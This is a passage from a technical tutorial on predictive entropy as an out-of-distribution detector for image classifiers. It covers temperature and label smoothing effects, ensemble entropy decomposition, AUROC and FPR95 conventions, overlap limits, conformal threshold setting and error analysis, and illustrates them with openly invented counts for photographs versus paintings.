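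If two classifiers each give the top class a probability of 0.94 and spread the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.33 nats with seven classes and 0.64 with 1,000. Dividing by the maximum possible entropy, which is the natural log of the number of classes, reverses the order, giving 0.17 and 0.09. An even split between two classes gives 0.69 nats in both classifiers, but 0.36 and 0.10 after division. Neither version consistently gives the same score to predictions that most people would call equally uncertain.

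Entropy also depends on which classes the classifier uses. ImageNet has separate classes for many dog breeds. If a classifier trained on it divides its probability evenly among ten breeds, the entropy is 2.30 nats, or 0.33 after division by $\ln K$. A PACS classifier that gives "dog" all the probability has an entropy of 0. Both have identified a dog, and no function of $K$ can remove the difference in entropy. Comparing detectors by how well each separates its own photographs from its own paintings avoids the need to put their raw entropies on one scale.

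### Entropy and the top probability

MSP depends only on the highest class probability, while entropy depends on all of them. Suppose one prediction gives 0.5 to "dog" and 0.5 to "horse", and another gives 0.5 to "dog" and 1/12 to each of the other six classes. The MSP is 0.5 for both, but the entropies are 0.69 and 1.59 nats.

If $q$ is the top probability, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H = \underbrace{-q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)}_{\text{depends only on } q} + (1-q)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

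Here $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other classes' probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. With seven classes it lies between 0 and $\ln 6 = 1.79$. At $q = 0.94$ the second part can add at most 0.11 nats, so entropy and MSP rank confident predictions in nearly the same order. At $q = 0.5$ it can add up to 0.90, enough for the two scores to rank a pair of images in opposite orders. For example, a prediction of 0.6 for "dog" with the remaining 0.4 spread evenly looks more familiar by MSP than the even split between dog and horse, but much less familiar by entropy, because its entropy is 1.39 nats and the even split's is 0.69. With only two classes $H_{\text{rest}}$ is always 0, and the two scores rank images identically.

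There is a good argument for MSP if the goal is to catch mistakes. If the probabilities are correct, the chance that the top class is wrong is $1-q$, however the rest of the probability is distributed. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) cites proofs that MSP is then the best possible score for deciding which predictions to reject. But a network trained on photographs may not give correct probabilities for paintings. The argument also doesn't cover unfamiliar classes, where every available label is wrong. For these, the way probability is spread over the lower classes may or may not be informative.

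### Temperature and label smoothing

Developers often adjust a finished classifier so that its probabilities better match how often it is right. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the most likely class, so accuracy stays the same, but the entropy changes. Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 increases the entropy of the photograph in the worked example from 0.33 to 1.35 nats and that of the painting from 1.58 to 1.84. A threshold of 1 nat separates the two images at $T = 1$ but flags both at $T = 2$.

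The two images moved by different amounts because the rate of change depends on the prediction:

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_p(z)}{T^3}$$

The numerator is the variance of the logits, with each class weighted by its probability. It is never negative, so raising the temperature never lowers an image's entropy. But changing the temperature can change which of two images has the higher entropy. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which temperature changes the order of two images by MSP, and their order by entropy changes as well. At $T = 1$, one image has probabilities of 0.20, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.20 and an entropy of 1.33 nats, while the other has probabilities of 0.30, 0.38, 0.26 and 0.06 and an entropy of 1.25 nats. At $T = 0.3$, their entropies are 0.79 and 0.97 nats.

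It is less clear how often this happens. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues that temperature changes the MSP order of very few images, because two images swap only at isolated temperatures and only if their logits are finely tuned. However, two images that swap at $T = 2$ can remain swapped at $T = 3$, so a large change in temperature can accumulate many swaps. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), raising the temperature to about 15 reduced a softmax score's AUROC for distinguishing right and wrong predictions from 84.1% to 78.9%, averaged over ten training runs. This drop means that the order changed, though 15 is an extreme temperature. Cattelan and Silva cite earlier work that used temperatures chosen to improve the probabilities, in which scaling made errors easier to detect for some ImageNet classifiers and harder for others.

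Label smoothing has a similar effect but acts during training. The network gets a target of, say, 0.9 for "dog", with the remaining 0.1 split equally among the other six classes, instead of 1 for "dog" and 0 for everything else. A network that meets this smoothed target exactly has an entropy of 0.50 nats on every familiar photograph, while one that meets the ordinary target has an entropy of 0. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore flag every familiar photograph for the first network and none for the second.

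Label smoothing can also change how predictions rank by uncertainty. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that across a range of large-scale tasks and networks, smoothing consistently made uncertainty less useful for separating right predictions from wrong ones. They explain that smoothing suppresses the largest logit more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, which narrows the gap between the two groups.

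A threshold therefore applies only to one trained model, with its weights and temperature, and not to every network of the same type. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for ResNet-50, a popular image classifier, with accuracies of 76.1% and 80.9% on ImageNet, and there is no reason to expect the same entropies from both. The "DEFAULT" option loads whichever set is currently best, which may change between software versions, so the experimenter should name the exact set in the code and report it with the threshold.

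### Averaging several predictions

Each network in an ensemble gives a predictive distribution for each image. A single network can produce a similar set of distributions if dropout stays on during repeated passes. The Eclipse Aidge tutorial uses 30 passes and includes a function that switches only the dropout layers back to training mode, so batch normalisation stays in evaluation mode.

With $M$ members and $p_{m,k}$ for the probability that member $m$ gives class $k$, the average is

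$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}$$

and the score is the entropy of $\bar p$. Software such as *probly* (2026), a library for measuring uncertainty, averages in this order, with ten members in its benchmark. Taking each member's entropy first and averaging those would discard their disagreement. If one network gives "dog" all the probability and another gives it all to "horse", each has an entropy of 0, and so does the average of the two. The averaged distribution is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69 nats.

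Averaging the members' logits also differs from averaging their probabilities, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. Averaging the logits is equivalent to multiplying the members' probabilities for each class, taking the $M$-th root and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which can give a confident member more influence. Suppose one member gives three classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.62 nats if we average the probabilities and 0.37 nats if we average the logits.

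### Splitting the entropy into ambiguity and disagreement

The entropy of the averaged distribution can be high because the individual members have high entropy or because they favour different classes. To separate the two, replace the first $\bar p_k$ in the entropy formula by its definition, then add and subtract $\log p_{m,k}$:

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k} \log \bar p_k = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k} \log \frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

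The second term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members' predictions from their mean. It is never negative, and is 0 only if all members give the same probabilities. It is also the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. If we pick a member at random and draw a label from its distribution, the mutual information is how much knowing the member reduces the entropy of the label, on average.

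Researchers usually call the first term aleatoric uncertainty, which is ambiguity that more training data would not remove, and the second epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that this interpretation is a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

Three pairs of members show the difference. Each pair averages to an even split between dog and horse.

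| Probability of "dog" from each member | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The entropy detector gives all three pairs the same score. A painting so sketchy that it could show either animal might produce the last row. Ideally, an unfamiliar image would produce the first row, because the training photographs don't determine the answer for it and each network can learn a different one, though the networks may still agree.

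The split requires more than one prediction. With a single network the disagreement is 0 by construction, as *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) notes for its single-model baseline. All the entropy then counts as aleatoric, even when the network is given a photograph of a violin and has no violin class. In an ensemble of $M$ networks, the disagreement cannot exceed $\ln M$. The maximum is 0.69 nats for two members and 2.30 for ten, if there are at least ten classes, so a threshold on disagreement doesn't carry over to an ensemble of a different size.

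## Reading the two histograms and setting a threshold

The experimenter can compare the saved entropies of the photographs and paintings by drawing a histogram for each set on the same axes. A histogram divides the range of possible entropies into intervals, called bins, and shows how much of the set falls into each. The two histograms show how well a single threshold could separate the photographs from the paintings.

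### Drawing the histograms fairly

Both histograms need the same bin edges, and they are easiest to read if all bins have the same width. The bar heights in each histogram should add up to 1. With raw counts for the 167 held-out PACS photographs and all 2,048 paintings, the bars for the paintings would be about twelve times as tall on average, even if the two sets had the same distribution of entropies.

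The number of bins affects how similar the histograms look. Wide bins hide differences within a bin, while very narrow ones create differences by chance. Overlap is the area the two histograms share, and it equals 1 when they match perfectly. If two samples of 100 images come from the same source and are sorted into 20 equally likely bins, chance alone lowers the overlap to about 0.75. With 1,000 images in each sample, it is about 0.92. Comparing two random samples of photographs, with the same bins and sample sizes as in the real comparison, shows how much overlap to expect by chance. If the photographs overlap with each other no more than they do with the paintings, the histograms give no evidence of a difference.

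Many classifiers are very confident about most photographs, so the leftmost bar can contain more than half of a set and hide large differences between the two sets. A second plot with narrower bins from 0 to 0.25 nats shows these differences. A logarithmic entropy axis also works, though entropies of exactly zero then need a separate bar.

The counts below are invented. They describe a classifier with the seven PACS classes, tested on 1,000 held-out photographs and 1,000 paintings of the same classes, so the two sets differ only in style.

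| Entropy (nats) | Photographs | Paintings | Paintings per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 700 | 350 | 0.5 |
| 0.25–0.5 | 130 | 150 | 1.2 |
| 0.5–1 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 1–1.5 | 50 | 180 | 3.6 |
| 1.5–1.95 | 20 | 120 | 6 |

The bins have unequal widths only to keep the table short. In a plot with these bins, the height of each bar should be the bin's share divided by its width. Otherwise the paintings' bar from 0.5 to 1 would be taller than the one from 0.25 to 0.5, even though the paintings are more densely packed in the narrower bin.

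### False alarms, detections and AUROC

A threshold $t$ cuts each histogram in two. The share of photographs to its right is the false-alarm rate $F(t)$, and the share of paintings to its right is the detection rate $D(t)$. At a threshold of 1.0, the detector flags 50 + 20 = 70 photographs and 180 + 120 = 300 paintings, so the rates are 7% and 30%. Lowering the threshold catches more paintings but also flags more photographs.

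| Threshold (nats) | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30% | 65% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 50% | 66.5% |
| 1.0 | 7% | 30% | 61.5% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 12% | 55% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of photographs accepted and the share of paintings flagged, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - F + D)$. It gives both sets equal weight whatever their sizes, and random guessing gives 50% on average.

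Plotting $D$ against $F$ for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, writes it as the probability defined earlier, with half credit for ties:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(H_{\text{painting}} > H_{\text{photo}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(H_{\text{painting}} = H_{\text{photo}})$$

A painting in the bin from 1 to 1.5, for example, has a higher entropy than the 93% of photographs in lower bins. If we treat images in the same bin as ties, it also gets half credit for the 5% in its own bin, which makes 95.5%. Averaging over all five bins gives

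$$0.35(0.35) + 0.15(0.765) + 0.20(0.88) + 0.18(0.955) + 0.12(0.99) = 0.704$$

or about 70%. The ties make this a rough figure. Depending on how the images are arranged within the bins, the true AUROC could be anywhere from 56% to 85%, and most of that uncertainty comes from the lowest bin. The experimenter should therefore compute AUROC from the saved entropies and use the bins only for plotting.

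The result depends partly on which images happened to be in the test. With 100 photographs and 100 paintings, an AUROC of 70% has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, compared with about one point with 1,000 of each. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) adjusted the false-alarm rates behind published benchmark results so that, with 99% confidence, they were not underestimates. This lowered most AUROCs by one or two points. They note that the top detector on these benchmarks often leads by only a fraction of a point.

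### A gap between the averages

Average entropies don't show how well a threshold can separate photographs from paintings, so the histograms are needed too. Using the midpoint of each bin, the、photographs in the invented table average roughly 0.31 nats and the paintings 0.68. The paintings' average is more than twice as high, yet no threshold in the table gets a balanced accuracy above 67.5%.

A more extreme example shows that the average entropies don't determine how well detection works. Suppose every photograph has an entropy of 0.2. If every painting has an entropy of 0.7, the AUROC is 100%. If 60% of the paintings have an entropy of 0.1 and the other 40% have 1.6, the average is still 0.7, but the AUROC is 40%, which is worse than chance.

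In *Know Where To Drop Your Weights*, Kamath, Gnaneshwar and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained a classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and tested it on the house numbers of SVHN, whose classes it had not seen. They averaged 25 predictions per image, using a relative of dropout that switches off individual connections instead of whole units. In one version, the mean entropy was 0.18 for the familiar images and 0.75 for the house numbers, and the AUROC was 88%. So if we pair a random familiar image with a random house number, the familiar image has the higher entropy in about one pair out of eight, even though the mean for the house numbers is about four times as high.

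Kamath and colleagues explain the detector by saying that unfamiliar inputs lead to nearly uniform predictions. Their average entropy doesn't fit this well, since a uniform prediction over ten classes has an entropy of 2.30 nats. A larger gap also didn't always mean a higher AUROC across their versions of the network. A version with a gap of 0.60 had an AUROC of 88.3%, slightly below the 88.8% of a version with a gap of 0.56, though differences this small may be noise.

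### Two quantities called FPR95

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. In the invented table, 7% of photographs have entropies above 1.0 and 2% have entropies above 1.5. If entropies are evenly spread between those values, a threshold of 1.2 leaves 5% of photographs above it. That threshold accepts the 70% of paintings below 1.0 and two fifths of the 18% in the next bin. The detector therefore wrongly flags 5% of photographs and misses about 77% of paintings, which is its FPR95.

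The name FPR95 makes sense here only if "positive" means in-distribution, so that accepting a painting is a false positive. Many papers use this convention, but others treat OOD images as positive and define FPR95 as the share of in-distribution images flagged when the threshold flags 95% of the OOD ones. Flagging 95% of the invented paintings would take a threshold of about 0.04 nats, which would also flag about 90% of the photographs. The same detector therefore has an FPR95 of 77% or 90%, depending on the convention.

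Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund found both conventions in the literature, along with papers that state neither (*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, 2023). The graph survey sets the threshold on in-distribution data, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) sets it on OOD data. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, calls OOD images positive but still sets the threshold where 95% of the in-distribution data is correctly classified. A reader comparing two results should check which data was used to set the threshold, since the word "positive" may not make that clear.

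AUROC is the same under both conventions if the score is reversed along with the labels. Reversing only one turns an AUROC of 70% into 30%, so a value well below 50% often indicates a coding mistake.

### The limit set by the overlap

The overlap limits how well any detector can do if it uses only entropy. Let $f(h)$ be the density of the photographs' entropies, meaning the shape their histogram would approach with more images and narrower bins, and let $g(h)$ be the density for the paintings. The overlap is the area under whichever curve is lower:

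$$O = \int \min\big(f(h), g(h)\big)\,dh$$

A detector based on entropy alone amounts to a set $A$ of entropies that it flags. Its detection rate is the area of $g$ over $A$, and its false-alarm rate is the area of $f$ over $A$, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\int_A \big(g(h) - f(h)\big)\,dh$$

The integral is largest when $A$ contains every entropy at which $g$ is above $f$, and no others. The total area under $g$ is 1, and the overlap accounts for $O$ of it, so the part of $g$ that rises above $f$ has area $1 - O$. The highest possible balanced accuracy is therefore

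$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - O) = 1 - \frac{O}{2}$$

Adding the smaller share in each bin of the invented table gives an overlap of 0.35 + 0.13 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.65. The threshold of 0.25 reaches the limit of 67.5%.

The quantity $1 - O$ is the total variation distance between two distributions, a relation that *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (2024) also uses. Reiser, Schlötterer and Granitzer (2019), in *Parallel Total Variation Distance Estimation with Neural Networks for Merging Over-Clusterings*, give the same limit on balanced accuracy but define the distance to be twice as large. They trained a network to tell groups of images apart, then used the relation in reverse to estimate the distance between the groups from the network's accuracy.

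A single threshold reaches the limit if the ratio $g/f$ rises with entropy, as it does in the last column of the table. Paintings are then more common than photographs at every entropy above some point and less common below it. If the ratio falls and then rises again, one threshold isn't enough. For example, the shares in three bins, from low to high entropy, might be 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for photographs and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 for paintings. The overlap is 0.6, so the limit is 70%. Flagging both outer bins reaches that limit, but the best single threshold flags only the top bin and gets 60%. Shares like these could occur if a classifier were unusually confident about some paintings and unusually unsure about others.

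The ratio also matters when balanced accuracy is not the goal. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to OOD detection. By this lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio of OOD density to in-distribution density gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate. So when $g/f$ rises with entropy, every entropy threshold gives the highest detection rate for its false-alarm rate among detectors that use entropy alone.

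Paplhám and colleagues apply the lemma to the densities of the inputs themselves, which nobody knows for photographs or paintings. Reducing each image to one number can increase the overlap but cannot decrease it, because two very different images can have the same entropy. A different score might therefore do better than 67.5% on the invented sets. The limit also assumes that the detector judges each image on its own, without using others from the same source.

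An overlap read from histograms is an estimate that depends on the choice of bins. Merging the two lowest bins of the invented table raises it from 0.65 to 0.67, and splitting them might lower it. With few images, narrow bins make the overlap look smaller than it is, so the estimated limit is too high. Choosing the best of many thresholds on the test images also makes detection look better than it is, because the best result is partly due to chance.

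### Setting the threshold from held-out photographs

In the invented table, the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy flags 30% of photographs, which few users would accept. Finding it also requires paintings, which should be kept for the reporting set. The usual solution is to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate and set the threshold from photographs alone. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that in-distribution data is enough to control false alarms, but trading them off against misses also requires out-of-distribution data.

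For a target rate $\alpha$ and $n$ held-out photographs, the procedure is:

1. Sort the photographs from lowest to highest entropy.
2. Compute $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ and round up to a whole number.
3. Use the entropy at that position in the list as the threshold.

The formula uses $n+1$ because the entropy of a new photograph from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of the $n+1$ gaps between and around the sorted entropies. With 167 photographs and a target of 5%, the position is 160, so the threshold is the eighth-highest entropy. With fewer than 19 photographs, the position is past the end of the list, and no threshold from the list can guarantee 5%.

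This is the calibration step of conformal prediction, a family of methods for turning scores into error rates with a guarantee. However, the guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of held-out photographs. With one particular set, the true false-alarm rate may be higher or lower. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives its distribution, which for false alarms is

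$$F \sim \text{Beta}(l,\; n + 1 - l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

provided there are no ties. The formula gives the following ranges for a target of 5%.

| Held-out photographs | True false-alarm rate in 95% of cases |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% to 10.6% |
| 167 | 2.1% to 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that with $n$ photographs and a target rate of $\alpha$, the variance of the true rate is about $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, so halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many photographs. *A Gentle Introduction* suggests about 1,000 for most purposes. With that many and a target of 10%, the true rate would typically be between 8% and 12%.

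Novello and colleagues checked the formula on about 530,000 house-number images, which they treated as in-distribution. They divided the images into 53 sets of 10,000, calibrated on each set in turn with a target rate of 10%, and measured the true rate on all the other images. The 53 rates varied around 10% almost exactly as the formula predicts.

For small sets, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, argue that a guarantee about the average over many sets is of little use to someone who has only one, and they propose a guarantee about that single set. The same idea works for the entropy threshold. With 167 photographs, setting the threshold at the eighth-highest entropy leaves a 40% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%. Setting it at the fifth-highest reduces that chance to about 8%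 but misses more paintings.

All these figures assume that the photographs were not used in training. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared thresholds set on training data with thresholds set on held-out test data in 96 settings with images, text and documents. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the average rate was 19.4% for thresholds set on training data and 10.0% for those set on held-out data. The formula also assumes that later photographs come from the same source as the held-out ones. If users switch to a different camera, a larger set of old photographs won't correct the threshold.

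### Unequal costs

A target of 5% is a convention, and the right rate depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026), which tests programs that flag AI-generated artwork, gives two examples. A news desk may accept many false alarms so that fewer synthetic images get through, whereas someone attributing artworks needs very few, because a false alarm labels a person's work as synthetic. For its own comparisons, the study chose each threshold by balanced accuracy on validation images and then kept it fixed.

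Maximising balanced accuracy is the same as maximising $D - F$, which medical statisticians call Youden's index. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* describes this as one of the oldest and most widely used rules for choosing a cut-off in diagnostic tests. The rule gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of misses.

To use other costs, suppose that a share $\pi$ of all inputs are paintings, that flagging a photograph costs $c_F$ and that missing a painting costs $c_M$. The expected cost per input is

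$$(1-\pi)\,c_F\,F + \pi\,c_M\,(1 - D)$$

Flagging an entropy $h$ lowers this cost when

$$\frac{g(h)}{f(h)} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_F}{\pi\,c_M}$$

Changing the penalties for errors changes how high the ratio has to be, but the detector still ranks the images in the same order. If each curve is weighted by its frequency and penalty, the lowest achievable average penalty is the area under whichever curve is lower at each point. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives this general result.

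If photographs and paintings are equally common and a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the ratio has to exceed 1, which gives a threshold of 0.25 in the invented table. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the ratio has to exceed 3 and the best threshold rises to 1.0. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag everything, because even the lowest bin has a ratio of 0.5.

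### When paintings are rare

A test set often has as many paintings as photographs, but a deployed classifier may get very few paintings. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are paintings. At a threshold of 1.0, the detector flags 30 of the 100 paintings and 693 (7%) of the 9,900 photographs. Only 30 of the 723 flagged inputs (4%) are paintings. In the test set with 1,000 of each, the same threshold flagged 370 images, of which 300 (81%) were paintings. The percentage is lower in deployment because photographs outnumber paintings 99 to 1, even though the detector's error rates are the same.

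The share of flags that are right is called precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi) F}$$

Raising the threshold to 1.5 helps only a little. The detector then flags 210 inputs, 12 of them correctly, for a precision of 6%. For half of the flags to be correct, the detection rate would have to be 99 times the false-alarm rate. A detector that still caught 30% of the paintings would have to flag no more than about 0.3% of the photographs, and checking a rate that low takes thousands of held-out photographs.

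The user also learns little when the detector accepts an image. At a threshold of 1.0, it accepts 9,277 images, including 70 paintings, so an accepted image has a 0.75% chance of being a painting, compared with 1% before the test.

Whether such a detector is worth running depends on how much worse it is to miss a painting than to raise a false alarm. When 1% of inputs are paintings, the threshold of 1.0 is the best choice in the table only if a miss is between about 28 and 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is less than about 17 times as bad, the best policy is never to flag anything.

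AUROC doesn't depend on how common paintings are, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes. This makes it useful for comparing detectors across test sets, but *What Information Matters?* warns that it can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. Some papers therefore add the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which averages the precision as the threshold falls and recall (the detection rate) rises. For the invented table, the AUPR is 68% with equal numbers and 2.7% with 1% paintings, while the AUROC stays at 70%. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without the share of OOD images in the test, and the graph survey reports it separately for each share.

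### Thresholds for different datasets

A threshold that works for one dataset can fail on another. Uhlemeyer, Lienen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Novelties with Empty Classes*, used entropy to find images of new classes before extending a classifier to learn them. They divided each entropy by $\ln K$ to get a score, and had trained the classifiers to give high entropy to blends of two training images.

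For handwritten digits, with 0, 5 and 7 held out as new, the threshold was 0.1. The new digits didn't get high entropies, but the familiar ones had entropies so close to zero that a low threshold still caught most of the new ones. For pictures of clothing, with trousers and bags held out, the threshold had to be 0.75, because predictions for T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, all familiar, also had high entropy, and a lower threshold would have flagged too many of them. In nats, the two thresholds are about 0.19 and 1.56. For two other collections, one of small colour images and one of animals, a wide range of thresholds would have worked.

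The best threshold for a single classifier can also vary with the unfamiliar images it gets, but a deployed detector has to use one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually treat each unfamiliar dataset as a separate task, so even a result at a fixed detection rate may use a different threshold for each dataset.

They demonstrated this with ODIN, a detector that uses MSP after raising the temperature and slightly altering the image. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, they chose a threshold that accepted 95% of its images. ODIN then missed 4.3% of the images in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and 50.9% of the house numbers in SVHN. A separate threshold for SVHN could have reduced the misses to 18.5%, but it would also have flagged 18.5% of the familiar images. The AUROC was 99.1% for Tiny ImageNet and 89.9% for SVHN, and someone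 reading only the second figure might not expect ODIN to miss half of the house numbers.

### What AUROC hides about the threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is 100% whenever every painting has a higher entropy than every photograph, whether the gap between the two sets is 1 nat or 0.001 nats. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that detectors with such different gaps are not equally useful. Many thresholds work when the gap is wide, but when it is narrow, a small change in the threshold or the images could cause many errors.

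They propose a metric called the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1, so entropies have to be divided by $\ln K$. The experimenter plots the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, $1 - D$, against the threshold, and averages the areas under the two curves. A lower AUTC is better, and a detector that scores every familiar image 0 and every unfamiliar one 1 has an AUTC of 0. The paper describes three imaginary detectors that all have an AUROC of 100% but have AUTCs of 5%, 29% and 43%.

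However, AUTC contains less information than the curves behind it. The area under the false-alarm curve equals the mean score of the photographs, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the mean score of the paintings. So if $\bar s$ is a mean score,

$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \bar s_{\text{photo}} - \bar s_{\text{painting}}\right)$$

AUTC is therefore the gap between the averages in another form, and it has the same weaknesses. In the earlier example, where every photograph has an entropy of 0.2 and the paintings average 0.7, the AUTC for seven classes is 37% whether the AUROC is 100% or 40%.

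AUTC can also improve without any change in what the detector can do. Squaring every score and the threshold leaves every decision the same, but generally changes the AUTC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations and that it weights both kinds of error equally. They also leave open whether a wider separation makes a detector more reliable on new kinds of images. A later study of arc welding, *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), describes AUTC alongside AUROC and FPR95, which is safer than using AUTC alone.

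Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' other recommendations are sounder. They advise choosing one threshold, using in-distribution data or a separate OOD set not used in the final test, and reporting both error rates at that threshold for every OOD set. The plot behind AUTC is also worth keeping because it shows how the error rates change if the threshold is slightly wrong. For the invented table, it would show that raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts false alarms from 30% to 17% but increases misses from 35% to 50%.

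## Finding out why the histograms overlap

The two histograms can overlap because some photographs have high entropies, because some paintings have low ones, or both. The overlap alone doesn't show which, and the cases need different responses. A photograph of a rider on a horse may have a high entropy because two labels fit it. A painting of a dog may have a low entropy because the classifier labelled it correctly, or because it confidently labelled the dog a horse. The experimenter has to look at the images to tell these explanations apart.

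### Sorting images by entropy and correctness

The high-entropy photographs and the low-entropy paintings are the most informative. In the invented table of 1,000 photographs and 1,000 paintings, 70 photographs had entropies above 1 nat and 350 paintings had entropies below 0.25. With seven classes, an entropy above 1 means that the top class has a probability of at most about 0.75, and an entropy below 0.25 means that it has at least 0.93. Suppose the experimenter now checks each prediction against the correct label and gets these counts:

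| Group | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70 high-entropy photographs | 42, often because several labels fit | 28, often because the photograph is hard |
| 350 low-entropy paintings | 320, because the classifier coped with the style | 30, confident mistakes |

With any threshold from 0.25 to 1 nat, the detector flags all 70 photographs and accepts all 350 paintings. If the goal is to notice any change of source, all 420 decisions are errors. If the goal is to notice only new classes, the 70 flagged photographs are errors, but the accepted paintings are not, because they show known classes. If the goal is to catch the classifier's mistakes, there are 72 errors, consisting of 42 flagged photographs that the classifier labelled correctly and 30 accepted paintings that it labelled incorrectly.

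The causes in the table are only guesses until someone checks them. A reasonable procedure is:

1. List the images in both groups and record whether each prediction is right. For an image of an unknown class, such as a violin, every prediction is wrong.
2. Mix them with equal numbers of randomly chosen photographs and paintings, and ask two people to describe each image without seeing its entropy. They should note which of the trained classes are visible, and whether the subject is small, blurred or cut off.
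3. Compare how often each property occurs in the sorted groups and in the random ones.
4. Change the suspected cause in the image and compute the entropy again.

The random images matter because it is easy to find something odd about almost any picture. Finding two trained classes in half of the high-entropy photographs means little if half of all photographs show two. The last step is the strongest test. If cropping the rider out of a photograph lowers its entropy from 1.2 to 0.1 nats, the rider probably caused the high entropy.

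### Photographs that fit several labels

*On Pitfalls in OoD Detection* (Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues, 2021) warns against using entropy to detect unfamiliar inputs because this method misclassifies ambiguous familiar inputs as unfamiliar. The paper demonstrates this with Dirty-MNIST, a version of the MNIST digits dataset with many ambiguous digits added. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes how Dirty-MNIST was made.

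They started with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from the list. They blended the lists for two digits and had the network build an image from the blended list. The new image might look partly like a 4 and partly like a 9. An ensemble of ordinary digit classifiers then assigned each image a probability for every digit, and the researchers drew several labels from those probabilities. They used the ensemble's disagreement to filter out junk images, and chose the rest so that each class had a wide range of entropies. This gave 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Dirty-MNIST combines them with equal numbers of ordinary MNIST digits.

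The researchers then discarded the ensemble and trained three new networks on Dirty-MNIST. The training data included thousands of ambiguous digits, so these were now in-distribution. The unfamiliar images were clothing from Fashion-MNIST. In the entropy histograms, ambiguous digits had higher entropies than ordinary digits, which had low ones, as they should. The entropies of the clothing images ranged from low to high and overlapped heavily with those of the ambiguous digits. Entropy separated clothing from digits with an AUROC between 83% and 84% for all three networks.

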